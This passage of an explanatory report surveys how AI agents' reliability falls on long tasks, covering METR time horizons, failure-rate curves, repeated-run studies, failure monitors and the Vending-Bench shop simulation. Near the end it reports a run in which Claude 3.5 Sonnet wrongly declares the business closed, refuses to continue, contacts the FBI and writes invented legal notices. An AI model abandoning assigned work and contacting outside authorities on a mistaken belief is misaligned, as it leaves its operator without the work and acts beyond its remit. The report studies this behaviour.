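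The newest results come from METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in which METR also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026) reports in a news article on the update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, that METR added much longer tasks and that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish jobs that take a person about a work week. The horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, growing about tenfold a year. The models still did worse than people on open-ended work that depends on judgment.

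"About a work week" is much vaguer than the January figures because it has no success rate or margin of error. If it means a 40-hour horizon at 50% success, the 80% horizon could be ten hours or four, depending on the slope of the curve.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting the failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise the horizons by 28–47%. Errors of this kind mostly shift all the models' horizons together, so they have little effect on the trend, but they do affect any judgment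 about whether a particular agent can be trusted with a four-hour job.

The estimated doubling time also depends on the starting date. In January, METR got 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. The November figure, about 110 days, is between the last two.

### The same agent at 80% and 99%

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and β = 1, so it completes half of the tasks that take a person two working days. At 80% success, 1/p − 1 is 0.25, so the horizon is 4 hours. At 99%, 1/p − 1 is 1/99, so the horizon is just under 10 minutes.

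With a flatter curve, the horizon shrinks much more as the required success rate rises. METR's horizons for Claude Opus 4.6, 12 hours at 50% success and about 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%, imply a β of about 0.6. With that slope, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of 1.6 hours and a 99% horizon of 27 seconds.

The 80% figure is also uncertain, and is probably too low. When METR tried other reasonable curves on recent models, the 50% horizons fell by up to 35% and the 80% horizons rose by up to 100%. Noise in the human times also lowers the 80% figure, because it mixes up long and short tasks and so flattens the fitted curve. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. After a rough correction for this noise, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell to 7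 hours 38 minutes and its 80% horizon rose to 1 hour 16 minutes, which reduced the ratio between them from about ten to six. METR stresses that the size of this correction is very uncertain.

Nguyen and Fithian found another problem with the shape when they used splines, flexible curves with no fixed formula, to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI models. Difficulty hardly rises across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In the flat stretch, a small change in an agent's success rate can also move its horizon a long way. GPT-5's 80% horizon was in that stretch when the model came out, at 25 minutes according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum thread that tracked METR's releases.

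### What if the failure rate is constant?

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler model of METR's results. It applies the constant failure rate described earlier to task length, so an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work that a task contains. A long task is harder only because it has more minutes in which something can go wrong. Each agent has a half-life, which is its 50% horizon, and its success rate on a task of length t is

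p = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a 16-hour half-life succeeds on 50% of 16-hour tasks and 25% of 32-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is about 5.2 hours and its 99% horizon about 14 minutes. These horizons are always 32% and 1.4% of the half-life because the model has no adjustable slope.

A Weibull curve, a standard tool for modeling the lifetimes of machine parts, lets the failure rate change as a task goes on. It gives the probability of success on a task of length t as p = 2^(−(t/h)^k), where h is the 50% horizon. The failure rate is constant when k = 1, falls during the task when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. The table compares the curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

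| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 32-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, β = 1 | 4 hours | 10 minutes | 33% |
| Logistic, β = 0.6 | 1.6 hours | 27 seconds | 40% |
| Constant failure rate | 5.2 hours | 14 minutes | 25% |
| Falling failure rate, k = 0.5 | 1.7 hours | 12 seconds | 38% |
| Rising failure rate, k = 2 | 9.1 hours | 1.9 hours | 6% |

All five agents have the same 50% horizon, but the fifth's 99% horizon is more than 500 times the fourth's. An operator who needs dependable work on hour-long jobs could use only the fifth.

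Ord's model does not fit recent agents well. With a constant failure rate, the 50% horizon is always 3.1 times the 80% horizon, but GPT-5's original horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes have a ratio of 5.5. One of the alternative curves METR tested, a Weibull, predicted held-out results about as well as the usual logistic curve. For Opus 4.6, the Weibull fit gives a ratio of about ten, which corresponds to k = 0.5. After the correction for noisy human times, the ratio is 5.5 and k is about 0.66, still well below the value of 1 that a constant failure rate implies. On this evidence, the failure rate falls with task length, and Ord's model overestimates the high-reliability horizons.

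It is less clear that any individual run gets safer as it goes on. METR's data compare different tasks of different lengths, and do not record the moment at which a run went wrong. Suppose that each task has its own constant failure rate, low for some and high for others. Averaged over tasks, the failure rate will still seem to fall, because the tasks that survive the early hours are mostly the easy ones. The earlier example of deployments, half of which never fail, works in the same way. (A 396-task experiment, the subject of the next section, also varied the length of tasks and repeated every run.)

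The distinction matters when deciding whether to split a long job into pieces. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of completing a 16-hour job, and the job splits cleanly into two 8-hour jobs that the agent starts afresh. With a constant failure rate, the agent has a 71% chance on each and still 50% on both. If the rate rises within a task (k = 2), perhaps because the agent loses track of its earlier decisions, splitting raises the chance of completing both to 71%. If the rate actually falls within a task (k = 0.5), splitting lowers that chance to 38%, because the agent has to get through the early period, when the failure rate is highest, twice. If the rate only appears to fall because the data mix easy and hard tasks, splitting makes no difference. An operator cannot tell from the curve alone which of the last two cases applies.

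### Why METR publishes no 99% horizon

The formula gives a 99% horizon for any agent, so METR could publish one. For Opus 4.6 it would be about 19 seconds, but that number depends almost entirely on a handful of failures on very easy tasks.

METR tested this by altering Opus 4.6's results so that the agent passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, then fitting the curve again. The 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results describe a better agent. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten the whole curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures the curve was steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours. The same formula would put the 99% horizon for the altered results at about four minutes, more than ten times the original figure.

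Thomas Kwa, one of the main authors of METR's original method, estimates that properly measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. That number makes statistical sense because an agent that fails 1% of the time has only a 5% chance of passing 300 tasks in a row, so 300 passes would be good evidence that it fails less often than that. With a band for every doubling of length between one minute and 16 hours, the test would need about 3,000 tasks, compared with the 228 that METR had at the start of 2026. The tasks have to be diverse because a set of similar ones may never include the kind that the agent fails in real use.

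The tasks would also have to be nearly free of mistakes. If 2% of them are impossible, or have a scoring program that rejects correct work, even a perfect agent would score only 98% at any task length, and Kwa points out that every model's 99% horizon would be zero. Ordinary benchmarks can fall far short of this standard. τ-bench, for example, had known faults in nearly half of its original airline tasks. METR adds that agents succeed 99% of the time only on very short tasks, which are harder to design and to time reliably.

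These obstacles are much smaller for an operator with one narrow job. A company that wants to know whether an agent can process its invoices needs several hundred of them with correct answers, rather than 3,000 varied software tasks. The result will hold only as long as new invoices are similar to the ones tested.

### Always, never and sometimes

A 50% success rate at the horizon could mean that the agent can do half of the tasks or that it has an even chance on each of them, which is the difference between agents A and B. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, around its original horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

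If those shares are exact and each mixed task has a success probability of 0.5, pass^8 is about 33%. An agent with an even chance on every task would have a pass^8 of 0.4%. So GPT-5 was far more consistent near its horizon than "50%" suggests, and it could be relied on to finish about a third of the two-hour tasks. Retrying helps less than one might expect, because even with eight attempts at each task, GPT-5 would have solved only about two thirds of them.

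Both the "always" and "never" groups are probably somewhat smaller than they seem, since a handful of runs can agree by chance.

Longer tasks may be less evenly divided. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, a post by a METR employee, gives results for Opus 4.6 on 19 software tasks that take a person more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably. It can therefore do about three quarters of these tasks for someone who can easily check the result and try again, but only about a fifth for someone who can't.

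An operator can use a reliable third only if they know in advance which tasks are in it. Task length doesn't identify those tasks, since all of GPT-5's tasks in this example were similarly long. The agent's own confidence might, but the Princeton researchers found that agents had hardly improved at telling their successes from their failures on GAIA.

### How much does a 50% threshold say about dependable work?

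The most common complaint about METR's chart is that nobody would employ a person who fails half the time. Kwa himself writes that some work is not worth automating below a 98% success rate, particularly where mistakes are damaging and hard to spot. He also expects that doubling an agent's time horizon will not halve the human effort, because the remaining failures will be more complicated and take longer to sort out.

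The usual answer to this objection is to look at the 80% figures. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer by foxphilip, raises the objection and then shows the 80% version of the chart. METR also expects the true horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% trends are very similar.

This is good evidence of whether dependable performance is improving, but only partly shows how good it is now. If the slope stays the same, the 50% and 99% horizons grow at the same rate, so the ratio between them stays constant. With β = 1 that ratio is 99, or 6.6 doublings. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length two years after the 50% horizon did. With β = 0.6 the delay is more than three years. An operator who sees a 50% horizon of 16 hours and plans to hand over 16-hour jobs unchecked could be years too early.

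The similarity of the two trends is also weaker evidence than it seems. METR reads both horizons from one curve with two adjustable numbers instead of measuring the 80% horizon separately, which is why Kwa calls the 80% figures "kind of fake". When METR compared ways of fitting the curves, the one that best predicted held-out results gave every agent the same slope. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that a shared slope does better than separate ones on all but one of their twelve measures. With a shared slope, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every agent, so the two trends are identical by construction. The slopes may still differ, but 228 tasks are too few to tell them apart, so METR's data could not show dependable performance lagging behind unless the lag were large.

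Even an exact 99% horizon would leave a second gap between that figure and dependable work, because METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates that at 80% success, METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for work inside the company, though Naam inferred the METR-style figures from another index of AI capabilities.

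### Comparing agents with people instead

In METR's data, people also succeed less often on longer tasks, and the curve fitted to their results crosses 50% at 98 minutes. (A task's length is based only on successful attempts, so a task can be 98 minutes long even if half the people who tried it failed.) On this measure, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, longer than that of the professionals whose times determined the task lengths.

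Some critics of the fixed threshold have therefore proposed using human performance instead. Their horizon is the task length at which the agent's success curve crosses the human one, and the agent is more reliable than people on tasks shorter than that. For GPT-5 this was about 4.5 hours. The measure is useful to employers, who are usually choosing between an agent and a person who also makes mistakes. It would also avoid holding agents to an 80% or 99% success rate that people would not reach.

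In practice, the crossing point is extremely unstable. Both curves are straight lines on a log-odds scale, and two nearly parallel lines can cross almost anywhere. The slope for Claude Opus 4.5 was very close to the human slope, which put the crossing point at 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. When the same analysis assumed that better-motivated people would succeed on 50% of the 16-hour tasks, instead of the 22% predicted by METR's human curve, the crossing point fell to 36 minutes.

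METR has doubts about using its human results in this way. It collected them to measure how long the tasks take, not how reliable people are, and its participants had limited incentives to persist with a hard task. Kwa says they often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. Such failures lower the human success rate and make the agents look better by comparison. A fair comparison would need people who are paid for finishing, know the project and can ask a colleague for help, as they could at work.

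Comparing success rates at a given task length is safer than looking for the length at which the human and agent curves cross. On 30-minute tasks, the fitted curves put GPT-5's success rate at about 78% and that of METR's human participants at about 65%. At 4.5 hours, where the curves cross, GPT-5 matches the human participants, but both succeed only about 36% of the time.

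## Repeated runs on longer and longer tasks

METR's tasks are mostly technical work on computers, so its curves don't show whether agents decline at the same rate in other kinds of work. Khanal, Tao and Zhou tested this in *Beyond pass@1* with 396 tasks, split equally among software engineering, web research and document processing. They sorted the tasks into four bands by how long a person would need to complete them. The short band includes tasks such as converting a 20-row table to another format, and the very long band starts at about two hours.

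Ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, attempted each task three times with each of two agent designs. In the basic design, the model alternates between reasoning and calling tools. The other design adds a notepad whose contents the model sees at every turn. The experiment produced 23,392 completed runs.

Khanal and colleagues defined four measures. Let p_t be the share of an agent's runs of task t that succeed. The reliability decay curve is the average of p_t over the n_d tasks in each length band d:

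R(d) = (1/n_d) Σ p_t

The variance amplification factor compares how widely p_t varies among longer tasks with how widely it varies among shorter ones:

VAF = Var(p_t, long and very long) / Var(p_t, short and medium)

The graceful degradation score gives partial credit. If s_j is 1 when the agent completes subtask j and 0 otherwise, and the weights w_j add up to 1, the score for a run is

GDS = Σ w_j s_j

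The meltdown onset point is the first step at which the agent's use of tools becomes disordered. At each step, a detector looks at the last five tool calls and calculates their entropy, a measure of how mixed they are:

H = −Σ q_i log₂ q_i

Here q_i is the share of the five calls that went to tool i. H is 0 if all five went to the same tool and 2.32 if they went to five different ones. A meltdown begins when H rises above 1.711.

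### How success fell with length

The table shows results for the basic design, averaged over the three runs. Meltdown rates are for very long tasks.

| Model | Short | Medium | Long | Very long | Variance factor | Meltdown rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 95% | 93% | 84% | 83% | 2.60 | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 93% | 94% | 84% | 82% | 2.49 | 19% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94% | 95% | 82% | 81% | 2.48 | 4% |
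| GLM-4.5 Air | 91% | 91% | 77% | 69% | 2.37 | 0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 84% | 62% | 46% | 52% | 1.26 | 0% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 73% | 53% | 59% | 61% | 1.02 | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 41% | 39% | 50% | 0.98 | 0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 77% | 48% | 22% | 31% | 0.71 | 0% |
| Mistral Nemo | 49% | 15% | 15% | 12% | 0.42 | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 11% | 4% | 6% | 0.26 | 0% |

Every model did worse on very long tasks than on short ones, but several did slightly better on very long tasks than on long ones. The kind of work mattered at least as much as its length. Averaged over the models, the partial-credit score in software engineering fell from 0.90 on short tasks to 0.44 on very long ones, while in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task that takes a person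 just as long. A time horizon measured on software tasks may therefore be of little use for predicting how well an agent processes invoices.

The fall in software engineering also came mostly from the weaker models. The top four still completed 75–82% of the long and very long software tasks, while Llama 3.3 70B completed 12%.

Rankings changed with length too, though less than Khanal and colleagues suggest. Their main example, GLM-4.5 Air, is fourth in every band when averaged over all three runs. They rank it first on short tasks and fourth on very long ones, but that ranking seems to use only one run of each task, because every percentage in it is a whole number of successes out of 99, the number of tasks in a band. The reversal between Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B is more convincing. Qwen3 30B was ahead on medium tasks, 48% to 41%, but behind on very long ones, 31% to 50%.

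Partial credit shows how far an agent got before it failed, which helps developers find the weak point but is less useful to a customer. One task asks the agent to require a login at four entry points to a web application. If each counted as a quarter of the job, an agent that protected three would score 0.75, even though anyone could still get in through the fourth.

### A variance factor that measures the wrong variance

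Khanal and colleagues describe the variance factor as a test of whether longer tasks make an agent's results vary more from run to run. They found that the strongest models had the highest factors and concluded that a high factor is a sign of capability. They advise choosing models with a high factor.

The factor can't support this advice because it compares different tasks, not repeated runs of the same task. Agent A from the first section has success rates with a variance of 0.16 between tasks, even though its results never change from run to run. Nobody can predict which of Agent B's runs will fail, yet its true success rates don't vary between tasks. Llama 3.1 8B has the lowest factor because it is a weak model that fails nearly every long task, which leaves little variance between those tasks.

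In practice, the factor provides almost no information beyond the average success rates. If every task were either always or never solved, the variance at an average success rate a would be a(1 − a). MiniMax M2.5 averaged 93.9% on the two shorter bands and 83.2% on the two longer ones, so this formula predicts a factor of (0.832 × 0.168)/(0.939 × 0.061) = 2.44. The reported factor is 2.60. For Qwen3 32B, the predicted and reported factors are both 1.26, and for all ten models the prediction falls inside the reported 95% interval. A model that solved 98% of tasks in every band would have a factor of about 1, similar to that of Llama 3.3 70B, a much weaker model.

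To measure unpredictability, evaluators need the variance within each task, p_t(1 − p_t), averaged over tasks. It is zero when a model always or never succeeds and largest when it succeeds half the time. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026), a paper on research agents, proposes that variation between runs also peaks at the edge of a model's ability, and that this edge will move to harder tasks as models improve. Three runs give only a rough estimate of a task's variance. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) uses at least 30 samples per question to separate consistent errors from random ones, and finds that the random share of errors rises with the length of the model's reasoning. This finding is better evidence that longer work makes results less predictable than the variance factor is.

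### What the meltdown detector detects

DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5 had two of the best success rates on very long tasks but also the highest meltdown rates, at 19% and 13% respectively. Khanal and colleagues' explanation is that strong models attempt complicated strategies that sometimes spiral out of control.

Some of the flagged runs may simply be competent software work, which a weak model seldom gets far enough to do. For five tool calls, H can take only seven values, depending on how many of the calls share a tool. The threshold of 1.711 lies between 1.52 (two tools used twice and a third once) and 1.92 (one tool used twice and three others once), so the detector can fire only when five calls in a row use at least four different tools. An agent that lists a folder, reads a file, edits it and runs the tests has already used four.

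This reading assumes the detector counts tools by name. If it also counted different arguments as different calls, it would flag most ordinary work, which doesn't fit the 0–4% rates for eight of the models.

The same rule makes the detector miss an agent that is stuck on one tool, because the entropy is then zero. Stuck agents are common. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) had people study 1,184 failed runs of coding agents step by step. In 15% of them, the agent mainly repeated the same approach after the run had become unrecoverable, and these repeats made up 29% of all wasted steps. In Khanal's experiment, the testing software also stopped any run that made an identical call three times within six steps, so some loops ended as ordinary failures with no meltdown recorded.

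Khanal and colleagues have not yet compared the flagged runs with a human-labelled set, so the detector's accuracy is unknown. They suggest restarting the agent from its last verified checkpoint when an alarm goes off, rather than abandoning the task. This would waste little work if most alarms were right, but it could interrupt runs that were going well if they weren't.

Catching failures in progress is hard even for a language model that reads the whole record of a run so far. Zhao and colleagues gave partial runs to such a monitor and asked whether each had already become unrecoverable. Given the task's requirements, the monitor identified only 28.8% of the unrecoverable runs. 82% of its alarms were correct, but it caught fewer than 9% of failures before they became unrecoverable.

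### Why the notepad did not help

The notepad design did not improve any model's partial-credit score on the two longer bands. Kimi K2.5's score fell by 0.14 and Mistral Small 3.2's by 0.13, while the scores of six of the ten models changed by no more than 0.03.

This is weaker evidence against memory than it seems. The agent could already see the history of its own run, so the notepad mostly repeated information. Writing notes used up steps, and rereading them every turn used up each run's fixed allowance of text. Each run also started with an empty notepad, so the experiment provides little evidence about memory that carries over between jobs, which an agent running a shop for months would need.

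### Does a longer task make each step harder?

Khanal and colleagues argue that success fell faster than a constant failure rate would predict. They treat a long task as four short ones, so Qwen3 30B, which completed 75.8% of short tasks, should have completed 0.758⁴, or 33%, of long ones. It completed only 22%. But by the same calculation, eight of the ten models, including all of the top four, did better than predicted on long tasks.

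They attribute the supposed extra decline to errors that cluster together. But for a given error rate per step, clustering increases the share of runs with no errors. If each of ten steps has a 5% chance of error, 60% of runs have no errors when errors are independent, compared with 95% when they always occur together. Success falls faster than the constant-rate prediction only if later steps are more error-prone.

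Their advice to split long tasks contains a similar mistake. They estimate that splitting would raise DeepSeek V3's success rate on very long tasks from 80% to 93%, its rate on short tasks. That would be true only if a single short piece had to succeed. If a task is split into four such pieces and all four must succeed, the chance of success is 0.93⁴, or about 75%, which is lower than the 80% for the unsplit task.

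Whether splitting helps depends on how the failure rate changes within a task, which METR's single-run curves could not show. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that more single-run data would not solve this. If every task has a failure rate of the same Weibull shape k, but some tasks are harder than others, METR's logistic curve with slope β is compatible with any k of at least β. A curve with a slope of 0.6 could therefore come from a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises during a task.

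Repeated runs of the same task can help show how the failure rate changes during it. If each task has its own constant failure rate, succeeding in all four runs of a task is as hard as succeeding in one run of a task four times as long with the same failure rate. The task length at which all four runs succeed half the time should then be a quarter of the ordinary 50% horizon. Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría's analysis of METR's runs, which found that this length was shorter than the ordinary horizon by a factor of only about 2.3 to 2.4. In Zhao's model this factor equals 4^(1/k), so k is about 1.6 and the failure rate rises as the task goes on. The falling rate suggested by METR's curves would then come from mixing easy and hard tasks.

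That conclusion also assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as easy as a one-hour task. Zhao tested the equivalent assumption on chains of simple arithmetic, in which each answer feeds into the next calculation. A 24-step chain and a 48-step chain began with the same 24 steps. Qwen3-8B got those steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued. In a later experiment, among runs with no earlier mistake, 1.8% failed on steps 19 to 24 of the shorter chain and 13.4% failed on the same steps of the longer one. The drop in accuracy was even larger for gpt-oss-20b on a pair of chains twice as long.

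Most of the loss on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, not from the request for more answers. On gpt-oss-20b, the lists accounted for about half. If real tasks behave the same way, splitting a job could help because the model would have less to read for each piece. But in these tests the models wrote single responses to artificial problems, with no tools and nothing to look up.

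### Gradual drift or an early mistake

In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) looks for the cause of inconsistent results by comparing a model's successful and failed runs on the same task. The data come from Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks in office and professional software. Each of 22 models attempted every task three times. All three runs succeeded for 12.5% of model-task pairs, all three failed for 65%, and the remaining 22.5% had mixed results. The mixed pairs are the useful ones because neither the model's ability nor the task's difficulty can explain why one run succeeded and another failed.

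For each task, Lee defines the usual solution path as the set C of tools that appear in more than half of the successful runs by models from other families. If T is the set of tools used in a run, the run's adherence to the path is

A = |T ∩ C| / |T ∪ C|

A run that uses all three tools on the path and one other scores 3/4. On one task, the path was to fetch a data file, write a file and declare the job done. In one run, GLM-4.6 did this in six steps. In another, it started fetching web pages at the sixth step, made 32 more calls off the path and never wrote the file.

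Across 488 pairs of one successful and one failed run, adherence to the path was 0.06 higher in the successful runs. Lee equates this to a 5.3-percentage-point difference in the chance of success. The successful run was closer to the path in about 60% of pairs, so adherence alone predicts success only weakly.

Lee concludes that agents drift gradually, because the difference in adherence was not statistically significant until three quarters of the way through a run. The estimates support this less clearly. The difference rose from 0.011 after a quarter of the run to 0.012 at the halfway point, 0.015 at three quarters and 0.039 at the end. Most of the increase came in the last quarter, when an agent that is already failing may try unusual tools or give up before using the final ones. Some of the drift could therefore be a consequence of failure.

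The step-by-step study of coding agents supports this possibility. Zhao and colleagues found that the decisive mistake typically came at step 7 of a 27-step run, while the first visible sign of trouble came around step 16. In one run, GPT-5 tried to enter a project folder at step 2, but the command failed without an error message. The agent then built an entire website in the wrong place and got its first error at step 23. Lee's measure can't detect this kind of early mistake, because the agent was using the right tools in the wrong folder and a list of tool names would have shown nothing unusual. Still, the two studies used different tasks, and hindsight can make an early mistake look more decisive than it was, so they don't rule out drift.

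Lee also found that a tool call off the usual path raises the chance that the next one is too by 22.7 percentage points. The effect is only slightly weaker in successful runs (20.7 points) than in failed ones (24.7). Agents often use the same tool several times in a row, which would produce much of this pattern even if the agent had not lost direction.

Lee proposes checking adherence three quarters of the way through and restarting the third of runs with the lowest adherence. Lee estimates that this would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%, but has not tested it. The estimate assumes that a restarted run will follow the path as closely as a successful one. But a restart is a new attempt, and the average attempt in the mixed pairs succeeded about 49% of the time, so roughly half of the estimated gain seems realistic. An operator also wouldn't know in advance which tasks were mixed,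 and restarting doesn't help with tasks that the model always fails.

### Counting errors per step

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) proposes a simpler account in which every step has the same probability r of succeeding. A task with H steps then succeeds with probability r^H, which is the constant-failure-rate model with steps in place of human time. The data are 10,664 runs of nine models on artificial tasks, such as tracking account balances or following a hidden chain of links. The formula r^H fitted better than two alternatives for 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task type.

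The formula fits badly for the most agent-like task, the hidden chain, in which the agent has to inspect each link to find the next. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of runs with eight links, so the formula predicts 0.87², or 76%, with sixteen, but the measured rate was 13%.

In Mittal's data, accuracy per step also falls from 58% in the first third of a run to 44% in the last third, which the paper presents as a rising failure rate. But a failure rate covers only runs with no earlier error, while this accuracy also includes steps taken after an error. When one wrong balance makes every later balance wrong, accuracy falls during a run even if the chance of a first error stays the same. If that chance were 5% at every step, 95% of balances would be right after one step and about 60% after ten.

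Mittal's projections for real work do not match the formula. From an average r of 0.61, Mittal projects a success rate of 42% on eight-step tasks and 24% on hundred-step tasks, but 0.61⁸ is 0.02 and 0.61¹⁰⁰ is effectively zero. To produce the published figures, r would have to be 0.90 for the eight-step tasks and 0.986 for the hundred-step ones. Mittal may instead have raised each model's reliability on each task to the power H and then averaged the results. As with pass^k, this gives a much higher number than raising the average to that power. In that case, no single value of r would describe the agents, and an operator could not use 0.61 for planning.

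The comparison of different ways to present the tasks is more useful. Success fell faster as steps were added when the agent's conversation history was shortened. Each doubling of the number of steps then halved the odds of success, but cut them by only about a third when the agent kept its full history. This seems to conflict with the arithmetic experiment, in which longer prompts caused most of the errors. The results may differ because of what the extra text contained, since Mittal removed the agent's record of its own work, while the longer arithmetic prompts added numbers for later steps.

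### From these models to current ones

Most of these percentages are for older models. Mittal's nine models include GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and Khanal's strongest models include Kimi K2.5, which Kimi K3 has replaced. Khanal and colleagues tested no proprietary models, switched off extended reasoning for the two Qwen3 models and limited every model's output to 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) per step.

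Reasoning can change how models fail as well as how they score. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) shows that models without extended reasoning make more mistakes when their context contains their own earlier mistakes, and that larger models are no less prone to this. Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on did not have this problem, even when their entire history was wrong. Results from models without reasoning may therefore exaggerate how much one error leads to another in current agents.

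Strong models also succeed less often as tasks get longer. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, lengthened tasks in stages and ran GPT-5 variants and Claude models on them. They measured length by the fewest actions that could complete the task, which avoids the mismatch between human time and tool calls in Khanal's document tasks. Success still fell with length, and a growing share of the failures came from bad plans and forgotten instructions.

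Run-to-run variation also persists in much newer models. In September 2026, Mercor (2026) reported results from four runs per task on its APEX-Agents 1.1 benchmark, where some of the information an agent needs is scattered across files and messages. GPT-6 Astra had the highest share of tasks passed in all four runs, at 56.3%. On some tasks, models searched the messages and pieced together the missing details in one run but never looked for them in another.

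## AI agents running a shop for months

In the tests by METR and by Khanal and colleagues, every run started fresh. Mistakes in a shop can do damage for longer, because stock from a bad order in March can still fill the storeroom in May. To study this, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, built *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a simulation in which an agent runs one vending machine. Each decision, such as what to order or when to refill the machine, is easy, but staying coherent over thousands of them is difficult.

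### How the simulated business works

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine. It finds wholesalers with a search engine and orders by email, and GPT-4o writes their replies using real information about each company. The goods arrive a few days later. A second AI model, the sub-agent, stands in for a human helper who fills the machine, collects the cash and changes the prices. Sales depend on price, the day of the week, the season, the weather, the variety on offer and random noise. Each use of a tool takes five minutes to five hours of simulated time, and the agent can also skip to the next morning.

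The model receives only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it can store older information in a notepad and two kinds of database. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages, and a run ended early if the agent failed to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The score is net worth: cash plus unsold stock at its wholesale price. One person, also new to the task, ran the same business for five hours through a chat interface.

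### The average and the worst of five runs

| | Mean net worth | Worst run | Mean items sold | Fewest items sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 0 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 473 | 65 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 89 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 | 0 |
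| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 108 |

These 2025 results are out of date, but they show how an average can hide failed runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned far more than the person on average, but only three of its five runs made money. Since the other two ended between $476 and $500, the three profitable runs must have averaged about $3,375. OpenAI's o3-mini made money in four runs, which averaged about $1,040. Someone with a single vending machine gets only one run, so they might prefer o3-mini's smaller but more frequent profit. However, five runs are too few to show that o3-mini fails less often.

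The worst net worth can also mislead. Sonnet's $476 is the starting money minus twelve days of fees, so an agent that sold nothing for 100 days would score only $300 without having run the business any worse. Gemini 1.5 Flash has the same worst result as Sonnet. The number of items sold is more informative. Six of the nine models sold nothing in at least one run.

Comparing the models with the person is unfair in one respect, because each model had five runs in which it could fail. A model that fails in 40% of runs has a 92% chance of failing at least once in five runs. The person thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however many times they played, but nobody tested this.

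An agent could also score well on net worth while managing the business badly. In its best run, Sonnet kept ordering new products when it could have refilled the machine from storage, and the growing stock counted towards its score. Of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini, only one ended with more than $500 in cash.

### From a late delivery to the FBI

Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days and began to go wrong when Sonnet treated an order as already delivered. The supplier's confirmation email had only given an expected arrival date. Sonnet told the sub-agent to put the goods in the machine, and the sub-agent reported errors because the storeroom was still empty.

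Sonnet had also misread the rule for when the business would end, as ten days without sales instead of ten days of unpaid fees. It had plenty of money for the fees, but it treated an ordinary delay as an emergency. At message 190, it searched the web for someone to contact about a system failure. Three messages later, it wrote to an executive team that did not exist, and at message 245 it announced that the business was closing.

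The simulation has no way to close the business, so it kept charging the $2 fee. Sonnet complained of unauthorized charges at message 311 and reported a cybercrime to the FBI at message 359. When an automatic reminder prompted it to continue, it replied that the business was dead and was now a police matter. Its later messages included invented legal notices and a declaration about the laws of physics. It never recovered, and the run ended with an empty reply at message 1,076, almost 700 messages after it refused to continue.

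Sonnet could have solved the original problem by waiting for the arrival email or checking the storeroom again later. Instead, it based each false conclusion on the previous one. After concluding that the business was closed, it treated even a correct $2 charge as evidence of theft. An alarm based on the mix of recent tool calls, like the one Khanal and colleagues tried, would have been little use after Sonnet stopped calling tools.

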